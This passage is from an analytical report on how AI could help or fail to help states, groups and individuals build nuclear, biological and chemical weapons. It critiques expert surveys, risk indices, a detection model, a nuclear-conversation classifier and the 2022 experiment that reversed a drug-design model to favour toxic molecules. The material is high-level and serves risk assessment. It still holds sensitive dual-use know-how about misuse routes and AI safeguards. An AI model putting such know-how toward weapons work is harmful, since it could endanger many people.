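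Intent is also very hard to observe. Paxton concludes that because biological tools are dual-use, using one is almost no evidence of what the user wants. He describes Anthropic's attempt to infer intent from both technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen with pandemic potential, and social ones, such as the credibility of the user's institution and any attempt to hide the user's location. Intelligence services with far larger resources have badly misjudged even state weapons programmes. Cross and Carus write that the Allies overestimated Germany's biological programme in the Second World War and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's, and that US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one towards the end of the Cold War. Data on non-state actors may be getting worse. Arnold and Mauroni report that in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland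 database on these actors' CBRN activity, and that the team can no longer maintain it.

Assessors should record intent as a separate judgement, with its own evidence and level of confidence. That judgement can be a matter of degree. *The INTENT Framework* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025) proposes indicators for sorting biological facilities into four risk tiers, instead of declaring each one compliant or not. Capability alone is not a threat, as Bajema and Zarka argue, but a coup, an election or a new enemy can quickly change a government's intent. Officials who need years to set up a control therefore can't rely on today's intentions lasting.

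### Four kinds of actor

Well-resourced states can use AI at every level of adaptation. Analysts can assess a state's intent by studying its government's strategy and past behaviour. The government may not be seeking mass destruction. Cross and Carus find that most biological programmes since the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination, so an assessor who assumes that a state wants a battlefield arsenal could miss the more likely use.

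Less capable states have a government's money, legal authority and patience, but lack some of the specialists or data they need. They may gain more from a given tool than an established power would, because they have more unsolved problems.

Organised groups can divide the work among several people, and some have money and trained members. They have no legal cover, so every purchase is a risk. Guns or explosives will also often serve their purposes. AI may help them most by doing the work of a specialist they lack. Anthropic describes a cell in Yemen that used its model Claude in place of software engineers on conventional guided weapons, though the cell already had hardware and expertise.

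Individuals differ mainly in what they already know, so the same model could be of little use to a lone novice and of considerable use to a lone microbiologist. Nobody can assess the intentions of everyone with an internet connection, so the assessor has to work with a rate, such as the number of known attempts per decade, despite the gaps in the data.

### Two records filled in

Bajema and Zarka's table of possible nuclear uses includes predictive maintenance, the use of AI to forecast equipment failures. Each entry gives the weapon, the stage and the type of AI, but most omit the actor and all omit the baseline. The table below completes the predictive maintenance entry for a state with a fuel-cycle plant (here, a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium). It also includes a record for a novice who asks a public model for explanations.

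| Entry | State with a fuel-cycle plant | Novice with a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | A government that wants more nuclear material from a plant it already runs | One person with no scientific training who wants to understand how a weapon works |
| Weapon type | Nuclear | A known biological weapon |
| Stage | Production | Research and development, reading only |
| Tool and adaptation | Predictive model trained on the plant's own records | General-purpose model, off the shelf |
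| Data | Years of sensor readings and repair logs, which the plant owns | None from the user; the model learned from public text |
| Baseline | Experienced engineers, a fixed maintenance schedule and ordinary statistics | Textbooks, videos and a search engine |
| Remaining barriers | Supply of raw material, IAEA safeguards, weaponisation and delivery | Model refusals, judging the answers, laboratory skill and every later stage |
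| Visible traces | Purchases of sensors and software, which look the same at a civilian plant | Account records at the AI company; almost none with an open-weight model |
| Result that would prove it wrong | The plant stands idle as often as before | Novices with the model do no better in a controlled test than novices with a search engine |

The effect in the state's record is modest, and an analyst can calculate it. Suppose output rises in proportion to running time, and better maintenance raises running time from 80% to 88%. The plant then makes 10% more, so a quantity that used to take ten months takes about nine. That could matter to a government that wants the material quickly, and to inspectors who need time to detect the production. The tool would not help a state that has no plant.

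The novice's record is harder to quantify. A model may well explain established science faster than a textbook and answer repeated questions, but that covers only the reading part of research, the first stage. To claim that this person could end up with a weapon, the assessor would need to add the laboratory part and then write four more records, for acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, each of which would have to hold. Changing a single entry can also change the answer, so the old conclusion no longer applies if the novice is replaced by a trained biologist, or the chatbot by an agent that runs design software.

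### The Bajema and Zarka study

Bajema and Zarka applied this kind of breakdown to all three weapon types and all five stages, looking five to ten years ahead. They had few real cases and little data to analyse, so they used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. Over a year they reviewed the literature, conducted preliminary interviews, ran a survey and held a workshop where experts from government, universities and industry worked through plausible near-term scenarios.

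The survey had about 150 questions covering every stage of the pathway, as well as operational planning and disinformation. Respondents rated their agreement on a scale for some questions and answered others in their own words. They saw the sections that matched their expertise and could skip questions outside it. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. The results filled more than 200 pages.

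The study's overall finding is that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", which implies that actors who are already capable gain the most. But other parts of the study suggest that AI may help countries newly seeking nuclear weapons more than established nuclear powers, and that mid-level actors gain the most in biology and chemistry. One way to reconcile these statements is that AI most helps actors who have enough skill to use it but still have problems to solve. It would then be a partial equaliser, narrowing the gap between middling and advanced programmes even if novices stay far behind.

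The sample was so small that, with 17 respondents on a chemical question, one changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points. If 12 of the 17 (71%) agreed with a statement, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 47% to 87%, even if the sample were random. This sample wasn't random. The respondents were mostly from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments, who may share assumptions. Their published summary uses phrases such as "most respondents" without percentages, so readers often can't tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

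The study also collected only opinions. Nobody tested whether a model changed what a novice or a plant engineer could do. Specialists know the barriers better than anyone because they have had to overcome them, but they may misjudge how quickly other people could learn with a tool that didn't exist when they trained.

Those opinions concerned the models of 2024 and 2025. The paper is dated September 2025, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released it on 29 January 2026. By September 2026, according to the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic had said that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This is an interested party's judgement, and being unable to rule out a danger is different from demonstrating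 one. The judgement also concerns sophisticated users, whom the experts already expected to benefit, so it is compatible with AI being an accelerator but doesn't show whether "not an equaliser" still holds for novices using the models of late 2026.

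## Nuclear weapons: help for existing programmes, and the contest between hiding and detecting

Experts expect AI to affect the spread of nuclear weapons less than that of biological or chemical ones. The main barrier is still obtaining fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which software cannot supply. But AI could help with much of the other work, and could affect how easily inspectors find a secret programme.

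### Help at each stage

Most of the nuclear specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed agreed that predictive tools could help with research and development, particularly simulation and 3D modelling, if the programme had good data. They rated generative tools as a modest aid and expected little help from them with classified designs. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect more because they think language models may guide less experienced staff through practical steps, and better simulation could replace some of the physical tests that outsiders can observe.

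AI may help a covert buyer find suppliers, but sensitive nuclear goods remain on export control lists however the buyer finds a supplier.

In production, AI mostly offers efficiency. The survey respondents thought it could help optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but that scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit its usefulness. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop, also warns that AI may be used in enrichment and in reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Predictive maintenance could keep a plant running for more of the year. Robots and 3D printers could make some non-nuclear parts, but respondents doubted their value for the most sensitive items, such as plutonium cores.

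Weaponisation still takes people with hands-on experience, even if AI improves the design. But modest help with weaponisation could matter more than it seems, because inspectors see little of this stage. Allison and Herzog point out that it can happen in small laboratories or scattered buildings, while making fissile material requires large structures or produces detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on fissile material.

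AI can improve the navigation and targeting of delivery systems. Several nuclear-armed states are also trying out AI in command and control, but that concerns the use of nuclear weapons rather than their spread.

### The fissile-material barrier

Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) similarly identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck. The two publications are not fully independent, since the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published the first and co-hosted the workshops behind the second. The Forum also represents AI companies, which have an interest in this conclusion. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting them, because an actor has to make or steal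 the material, and both are physical tasks.

Making fissile material takes a plant, feed material and a long period of operation. AI might increase an existing plant's output by 10%, but a programme without a plant would gain nothing from that improvement.

Theft is the route where AI might help an actor that has no plant of its own. Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, which work partly because outsiders don't know the layout, the security systems or the transport schedules. Experts at the Forum's workshops worried that AI could piece together scattered public information, help plan an attack or produce convincing messages to deceive staff. Nuclear operators publish a lot about their work, which was safer when people had to request the documents and read them themselves. The Forum describes these abilities as theoretical and its findings as preliminary. It expects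 AI to speed up existing threats rather than create new ones.

Radiological devices need no fissile material. The usual example is the "dirty bomb", which combines conventional explosives with radioactive material (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, so an attacker has more places to look, but such a device causes far less contamination and disruption than a nuclear explosion. The idea is simple and well known, so a chatbot can add little. The main obstacles are obtaining a radioactive source and handling it without being killed.

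### Secret data

Secrecy leaves little data for training a specialised nuclear model. Bajema and Zarka see limited use for AI in nuclear design, because states without classified data have too little to train on and advanced nuclear states have already optimised their designs.

Allison and Herzog think general-purpose models may get round this. Specialised tools tend to appear only when an industry will pay for them, whereas general-purpose models improve at mathematics, coding and science because ordinary customers want those skills. A weapons programme can use the same skills. They are right that the skills carry over, but skill in physics does not provide secret measurements. A simulation that nobody has checked against a real test may be wrong in ways its user cannot see.

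Bajema and Zarka warn that as states digitise their weapons data, thieves could steal it with AI-assisted cyberattacks. The tools for such attacks are improving. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities.

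### Testing what public models know

Secrecy also makes it hard to find out what a public model can do for a weapons programme. OpenAI tested its o1 model and concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. But the company said it could not properly assess certain steps because it had used no classified information.

A company can instead let the government test its models. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. Anthropic has publicly described the testing, but has not described the findings about the models' nuclear knowledge.

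The work did produce a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear technology as worrying or harmless. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a security classification level the company could use. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms, giving an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

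Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In real use almost every nuclear conversation is harmless, so false alarms matter much more. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Once deployed, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second tool cleared them after looking at several conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It may well be useful, but its accuracy figure describes how well it spots worrying requests, so an assessor cannot use that figure to estimate how much the model's answers would help.

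Newer government testing has not publicly filled the gap. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the voluntary US tests finalised in August 2026 measure hacking ability. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Herzog and colleagues want a standing forum where developers and weapons experts decide together which new abilities need limits, since developers usually see these abilities first and weapons experts can judge their importance. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models. This suits AI companies, but it also makes sense if obtaining nuclear material is the main obstacle to building a weapon.

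### Existing programmes and newcomers

A state with a weapons programme already has the data, plants and specialists that AI tools need. The United States is the clearest public example. NNSA (2025) announced in August that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. In June 2026, NNSA unveiled Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. According to agency figures in ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026), the work cost a fifteenth as much as conventional methods and was seven times as fast. Scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests.

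This shows that an established programme can make practical use of the tools. It doesn't show how much AI contributed, because NNSA changed the computing and the manufacturing at the same time. The figures come from a press release and concern a test vehicle rather than a warhead. American gains also don't spread nuclear weapons to anyone new, so they are better evidence of who can use AI well than of proliferation.

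Some argue that newcomers could gain more from AI because they have more left to learn. Bajema and Zarka think it could help them sort through technical literature, reverse-engineer equipment and automate error-prone manufacturing. Allison and Herzog add that a government once put off by the difficulty of building a bomb might start to think it feasible.

A. H. Montgomery argues that states may struggle to bring new technologies into a nuclear programme, as many did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. That is plausible for desk work, but Ukraine's hobbyists could also buy drones, and nobody can buy an enrichment plant in the same way.

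Both arguments apply most to states that have nuclear facilities but no weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that understand the complete fuel cycle and have not built a bomb. These states have plants or can build them, but they still have problems to solve before they could make a weapon. A country starting from nothing may learn more from AI, but it would still need a plant.

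### AI on the inspectors' side

Inspectors do much routine work that AI could reduce. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked over 24,000 seals, kept almost 1,400 cameras running and obtained about 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The most developed use of AI in safeguards is reviewing camera footage. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is rolling out a tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the events needing close manual review by 98%, from 700 in six months to 11. The Centre, which built the tool, writes that it still spots everything that matters, but doesn't say how often it misses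 events, which is the error that would help someone diverting material. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, who introduced the tool in a technical paper, write that no pretrained models existed for this kind of footage, so inspectors have to train their own. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from a US national laboratory, explores using general models that handle both images and text to review the IAEA's growing volume of footage.

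According to the IAEA's workshop summary, AI already helps staff prioritise open-source information and review footage, but it must not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. This caution is sensible because a false accusation could cause a diplomatic crisis. This caution also slows adoption. Schiff and Ashtakala, in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, find that there are still gaps in moving from pilot projects to wider use.

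Faster review of footage helps at sites where inspectors already have cameras. To find hidden plants, analysts instead use satellite images, heat sensors and trade records. Allison and Herzog say that combining AI with thermal images shows early promise, but automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their sites.

Some questions also require an inspector on site. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported in June that Iran had not told the IAEA how much of its enriched uranium had survived US and Israeli attacks, or where it was. By the agency's estimate, Iran's stockpile before the attacks included 440.9 kg of uranium at enrichment levels as high as 60%. The IAEA first wanted to check whether its seals were intact and whether anything was missing, which required Iran to let inspectors in.

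### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog turn this contest into a simple mathematical model. *P(t)* is an index of proliferation-enabling technologies, which make a secret programme easier to run or hide. *D(t)* is an index of detection-enhancing technologies, such as satellites and sensors. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the gap between them at time *t*:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

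A positive index means the state hiding something has the advantage, and a negative one means the inspectors do. For 2025, *P* is set at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30.

*P* grows smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for commercial reasons. It follows an S-shaped curve that climbs quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits:

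P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here *g* is the growth rate. *D* rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. For instance, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in states that accept it.

The chance of detecting a secret programme then depends on the gap:

Probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

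Allison and Herzog give this formula with conflicting signs in different places, and only the version shown here matches their explanation. They set the minimum chance of detection at 10%, because any secret programme might make a mistake. They also assume an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, based on ten capable states that each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting one.

In the "Limited AI" scenario, for example, the growth rate is 0.23 a year, so *P* initially doubles about every three years. Detection improves by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. *P* catches up with *D* at 55 after 6.27 years. The second upgrade raises *D* to 59, but *P* has already reached 60 by then. By year 10, *P* is about 80 and the index is about +21.

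After the crossover, detection soon drops close to its 10% floor, so about 90% of attempts go undetected. The paper adds up the risk continuously over the decade, but a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Multiplying 0.05 attempts a year by 0.90 and by the remaining 3.73 years gives about 0.17 undetected attempts, which means a 16% chance of at least one over the decade (1 − e^(−0.17)).

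The other scenarios assume faster growth, with *P* doubling every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Allison and Herzog also test a detection "moonshot", with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and sensors that are combined better. In another variation, "opportunism", the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold because a large lead for concealment over detection tempts more states.

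| Scenario | Year *P* overtakes *D* | Undetected attempts in ten years | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progress is moderate, but that if progress is very fast, governments would do better to control the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. In the Transformative scenario, the moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months, because *P* has pulled ahead before most of the upgrades arrive.

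The paper calls the index a heuristic, or aid to thinking, and not a forecast. That warning matters more than the exact figures in the table. Nobody has measured *P* or *D*, and in the first column of results the expected number of attempts is roughly 0.045 times the number of years that concealment leads. The results therefore depend heavily on the chosen starting values and growth rates. At the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99%, which is hard to believe given the paper's own account of how inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme.

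The moonshot's near-perfect score under Limited AI also depends on the analysis stopping at ten years. By the paper's formula, *P* would overtake the improved detectors at about year 10.3 unless governments upgraded them again. The moonshot gains about four years, which is useful but far from eliminating the risk.

Allison and Herzog write that raising the 10% detection floor to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, this change cuts the share of attempts that escape detection from 90% to 85%, which lowers the risk by about 6%.

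The model's biggest weakness is its treatment of fissile material, which enters only through the ceiling on *P*. Allison and Herzog vary that ceiling between 100 and 140, but ordinary detection never rises above 59, so they never test a world in which the difficulty of making material keeps concealment permanently behind detection. Most nuclear experts in Bajema and Zarka's study would probably say we live in that world now. The seven-month doubling time also comes from general AI abilities such as coding, and gains in these do not make an enrichment plant harder to see at the same rate. To argue that the index is moving towards concealment, an assessor would need evidence that AI is making such plants smaller, quicker to build or harder to see.

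## Biological and chemical weapons: more digital science, and physical barriers that remain

Biological and chemical weapons have no single barrier as high as the need for fissile material in nuclear weapons. Instead, there are many smaller obstacles, such as knowing what to make, making it without getting hurt, keeping it stable and getting it to a target. AI can help with some of these, so most experts expect it to matter more here than in the nuclear field.

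Civilian industry is the main reason AI could contribute more to biological and chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Drug companies design molecules, grow organisms and scale up production, and they pay for software that improves this work, whereas nobody outside a weapons programme pays for better warheads. Biologists and chemists have also digitised much of their data, and their laboratories use equipment that would suit a weapons programme.

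In the chapter on chemical weapons in the collection *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Marc-Michael Blum argues that a secret programme could hardly compete with private companies for money and talent, so it would do better to exploit what those companies have already developed. He thinks this is the only way non-state actors could develop new chemical weapons. He worries most about start-ups, which rarely have the money or staff to defend themselves against a hostile government.

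The scale of a weapons programme also affects how easily it can be hidden. A state that wants a poison for an assassination can make enough in a small laboratory that is fairly easy to hide. Preparing for chemical warfare takes special munitions, storage and trained troops, which give inspectors much more to find. Even the smallest programme to make nuclear material needs an industrial plant.

The table sets out, in general terms, what the specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study expected at each stage.

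| Stage | Biological: possible help | Biological: what stays hard | Chemical: possible help | Chemical: what stays hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Literature searches by general-purpose models; new proteins from design models | Living systems are unpredictable, so designs need laboratory tests | Toxicity estimates, new molecules and plans for making them | Skilled chemists still have to show that a design works |
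| Acquisition | Finding out what is needed and who supplies it | Controls on dangerous strains; suppliers' checks on customers | Finding materials and suppliers | Getting large quantities unnoticed |
| Production | Automating routine laboratory work; tuning growing conditions | Biological variation and the need for containment | Tuning reactions; automating some tasks | Toxic exposure, complex reactions and scale |
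| Weaponisation | Little, because relevant data is scarce | Keeping the agent alive and effective | Some help with device design | Purity, stability and practical testing |
| Delivery | Planning and weather forecasts | Unpredictable organisms and surroundings | Planning and weather forecasts | Changeable conditions at the target |

### Biological weapons

The experts expected the largest gains in early research. A majority of respondents to Bajema and Zarka's survey agreed that predictive models could use genetic data to help select or modify pathogens, if the data was good and well labelled. Many added that biology remains "messy" and that a design still has to work in a laboratory and in a living host.

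Design has advanced quickly since that survey. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed protein binders against 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, and finding one is an important step in developing many drugs. Claude is a general-purpose model, so the result makes the distinction between chatbots and specialised design tools even less clear. Anthropic also said that protein design and some other biological research abilities were not generally available in its most capable model. The company has a commercial interest in impressive results, but it also gave up some customers by restricting access.

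Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is much easier than designing a pathogen, because binding is a single function that a laboratory can measure. A pathogen has to survive, infect a host, multiply despite the immune system and perhaps spread to others. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that AI models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Assessors should therefore be wary of concluding that AI can design a pandemic because it can design proteins.

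One much-discussed fear is a weapon that harms only one ethnic group. In the collection by Reinhold and colleagues, the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos traces this concern through several official reports, including a 2020 report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which noted that large collections of human genomes could reveal which populations are more susceptible to infection. Most of Bajema and Zarka's respondents agreed that AI can find genetic markers that are more common in some populations. But they said markers unique to one group are rare, so a weapon could not target one group precisely, though it might affect groups unequally.

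Bajema and Zarka's study contains conflicting results on biological production. In the survey, experts saw AI and automation as a major help in scaling up, especially for well-resourced actors, but the table of trends from the expert discussions lists only a limited effect for AI. These results could both be true if AI improves a working facility but does little for somebody trying to build one, much as predictive maintenance helps a state that already has an enrichment plant. The published summary doesn't resolve the conflict, so an assessor shouldn't quote either result as the study's finding.

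The experts expected mid-level actors to gain most from AI. Bajema and Zarka describe these actors as scientists who lack knowledge of weaponisation, and also include state programmes seeking new agents. This is a little odd, because the same experts expected AI to help least with weaponisation. Such a scientist might get through the research much faster and still be unable to weaponise the result. AI would change the outcome only if it helped with weaponisation or if the scientist's aim required little of it. The experts thought aims were moving that way, from battlefield use towards assassination and economic disruption.

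The main disagreement about less skilled actors is whether AI can replace tacit knowledge. Bajema and Zarka's experts consistently said that it cannot replace hands-on biological skill. By contrast, the Belfer Center's assessment of AI and biology is that language models and open-source biological tools will help users reason through laboratory procedures and fix problems, and so substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. The Center calls this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, drawing on conversations with experts, likewise concludes that general-purpose models may substantially reduce the expertise needed to use specialised biological tools.

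These claims can be reconciled because some tacit knowledge can be put into words and some can't. An experienced colleague could, if asked, say which of five possible mistakes probably ruined an experiment, and AI can supply some of that advice. It can't give the user steady hands or notice something the user failed to mention. Expert opinion can't settle how much of the barrier each kind accounts for, so researchers have begun running laboratory trials with novices.

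### Where the 23% figure comes from

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, a study by the research institute RAND and the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* helped to spread this figure.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts. A search found 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite, and the team chose 57 finalists at the leading edge of their categories.

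The team rated each finalist on the abilities that could matter for misuse, its maturity (roughly, how developed and usable it is), and its availability. They combined these ratings into a composite score, which placed the tool in one of three groups. They saw no need for immediate action on 51% of the finalists, advised considering action on 26%, and recommended action on 23%.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 are in the lowest group. Several of the Red tools could predict changes that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine developers need the same predictions, so a Red tool can also have good uses.

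The team picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so they don't represent the other 1,074, and the result doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Dividing 13 by all 1,131 tools, which gives about 1%, would also be wrong because the team didn't score the rest. With only 57 tools, moving one between groups changes the result by almost two percentage points.

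Zakaria describes the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including hands-on and computational tests, so a Red rating is a recommendation to examine a tool more closely. The index doesn't directly measure uplift, meaning how much a tool would help a particular actor over a baseline. "High misuse potential" is a fair short description of a Red rating, but many readers will take it to mean that somebody has demonstrated the misuse.

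The score also mixes ability with access. If easier access raises a tool's score, some open-source tools may be in the Red group partly for that reason. The scoring method would then partly explain the finding that 8 of the 13 are fully open-source. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools were finalists. Withholding the names is a sensible precaution against advertising the tools, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

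An equally thorough search today would probably also produce a rather different list, because most of the 57 finalists had come out in the 18 months before the research. The index rates each tool on its own, but Zakaria warns that connecting the tools to general-purpose models and agents could lower the barriers to misuse. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date. It will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments.

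### Chemical weapons

Experts expected smaller changes in chemistry. Bajema and Zarka found a strong consensus that predictive models can help estimate toxicity and design new agents, given enough data, and many respondents noted that such tools already existed. But the gains looked incremental, mainly because most actors don't need a new agent when the old ones work.

The experts expected AI to improve known families of agent more than to invent new ones. They saw the most potential in toxins, poisons that living things produce, which fall between biology and chemistry. They thought AI would be most useful for acquisition and for planning how to make a substance, and would most help people with some background in chemistry.

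Software can make chemical weapons production more efficient, but a person who mishandles a nerve agent may still die. Respondents to the survey thought it an overstatement to say that AI and robotics could automate most stages of chemical production. Automated chemistry lags behind automated biology because reactions can be complex and somebody has to manage the hazards.

Two cases in Blum's chapter show how much can go wrong afterwards. Islamic State had territory, money and recruits, and it produced poor-quality sulfur mustard. It had little success with the agent because it failed to weaponise it properly and had no adequate plan for using it. In Germany in 2018, a supporter of the group with no scientific training made a small amount of the plant toxin ricin, with help from contacts on a messaging service. Police arrested him before he could attack, and Blum doubts that his planned weapon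 would have spread much working toxin.

The German case shows that a complete novice can sometimes make a toxic substance if somebody explains how, and Blum accepts that an AI system could in principle have done the explaining. But making the substance didn't give the novice an effective weapon. Taken as a whole, the case doesn't show that AI is harmless or that it is decisive.

The argument that existing methods are good enough also depends on the attacker's aim. It is strong for a terrorist group that wants to kill people, since such a group has little reason to spend scarce money on an untested poison. It is weaker for a state. Blum expects governments that break the ban to prefer small, deniable operations, or agents that irritate or incapacitate rather than kill. Old programmes may not have produced agents that suit these aims, and governments could disguise research into new incapacitating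 agents as work on medicines or riot control. AI could help with that research, and the list of Cold War weapons is a poor guide to how much.

### The 2022 drug-discovery experiment

The best-known demonstration of AI and chemical weapons began as a thought experiment. In 2021 the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which used AI to look for new medicines, was preparing for a conference in Switzerland on new developments in chemistry and biology. Its software normally gave lower scores to molecules it predicted would be toxic. For the experiment, the team reversed the scoring to favour toxic molecules, and within six hours the software had produced about 40,000 candidates.

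The candidates included known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data, as well as many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The company published the experiment in 2022 with scientists from King's College London and Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against such weapons. The company withheld the list of molecules. The article became the most read in its journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and then featured in a Netflix documentary. Lentzos, who co-wrote the article, writes that the documentary was more alarmist than they would have liked.

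A list of candidate molecules is still several steps from being a weapon. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the team didn't make or test the new molecules. Because the list is secret, outsiders can't check the predictions either. Some candidates might be impossible to make or too unstable to store. Even if one worked, somebody would still have to produce it in quantity and build a way to deliver it. Blum raised a version of this objection in a 2022 article in the same journal, "No chemical killer AI (yet)". Critics like him also argued that new agents would be unnecessary because the existing ones are toxic enough.

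The investor Vijay Pande went further, writing that molecules can easily be toxic, which is partly why designing drugs is hard, so the result was neither new nor frightening. Blum thinks this is misleading. A chemical weapon must be extremely toxic and have the right physical properties, and states produced and stockpiled fewer than ten such agents in significant quantities during the Cold War. Blum suggests that designing a good chemical weapon may be as difficult as designing a good drug. This counters Pande's argument, but it also weakens the case for alarm about the experiment, because predicting toxicity addresses only one of several requirements.

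The experiment showed that specialists can quickly make a small change to a tool built to avoid harm so that it searches for harm instead. In a use-case record, the actor would be an expert company with its own software, and the stage would be the beginning of research and development. The experiment did not show what a novice could do. The need for experts has since shrunk somewhat, because AI agents in the tests by Muthupandiyan and colleagues could roughly rebuild a closed-source program for designing molecules. Anyone seeking a weapon would still have to make and test the molecules.

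### The OPCW's scientific advice

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, is the fullest official assessment of AI and chemistry. It was written by a temporary group of 15 experts from 14 countries, set up under the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. They worked through 2025, heard 26 presentations and agreed on 16 recommendations by consensus.

The group gave most attention to two developments. The first is software for planning how to make a chemical. One version of this planning, called retrosynthesis, starts from the desired molecule and works backwards to simpler ingredients. This used to take long experience. The group found that AI tools can reduce the time and expertise needed, and that some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are. This finding covers only planning, and the group lists access to ingredients, equipment and supply chains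 as separate barriers.

The other development is automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. These systems could let people run advanced experiments without much practical skill. They remain most common in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread as suppliers sell more standardised equipment.

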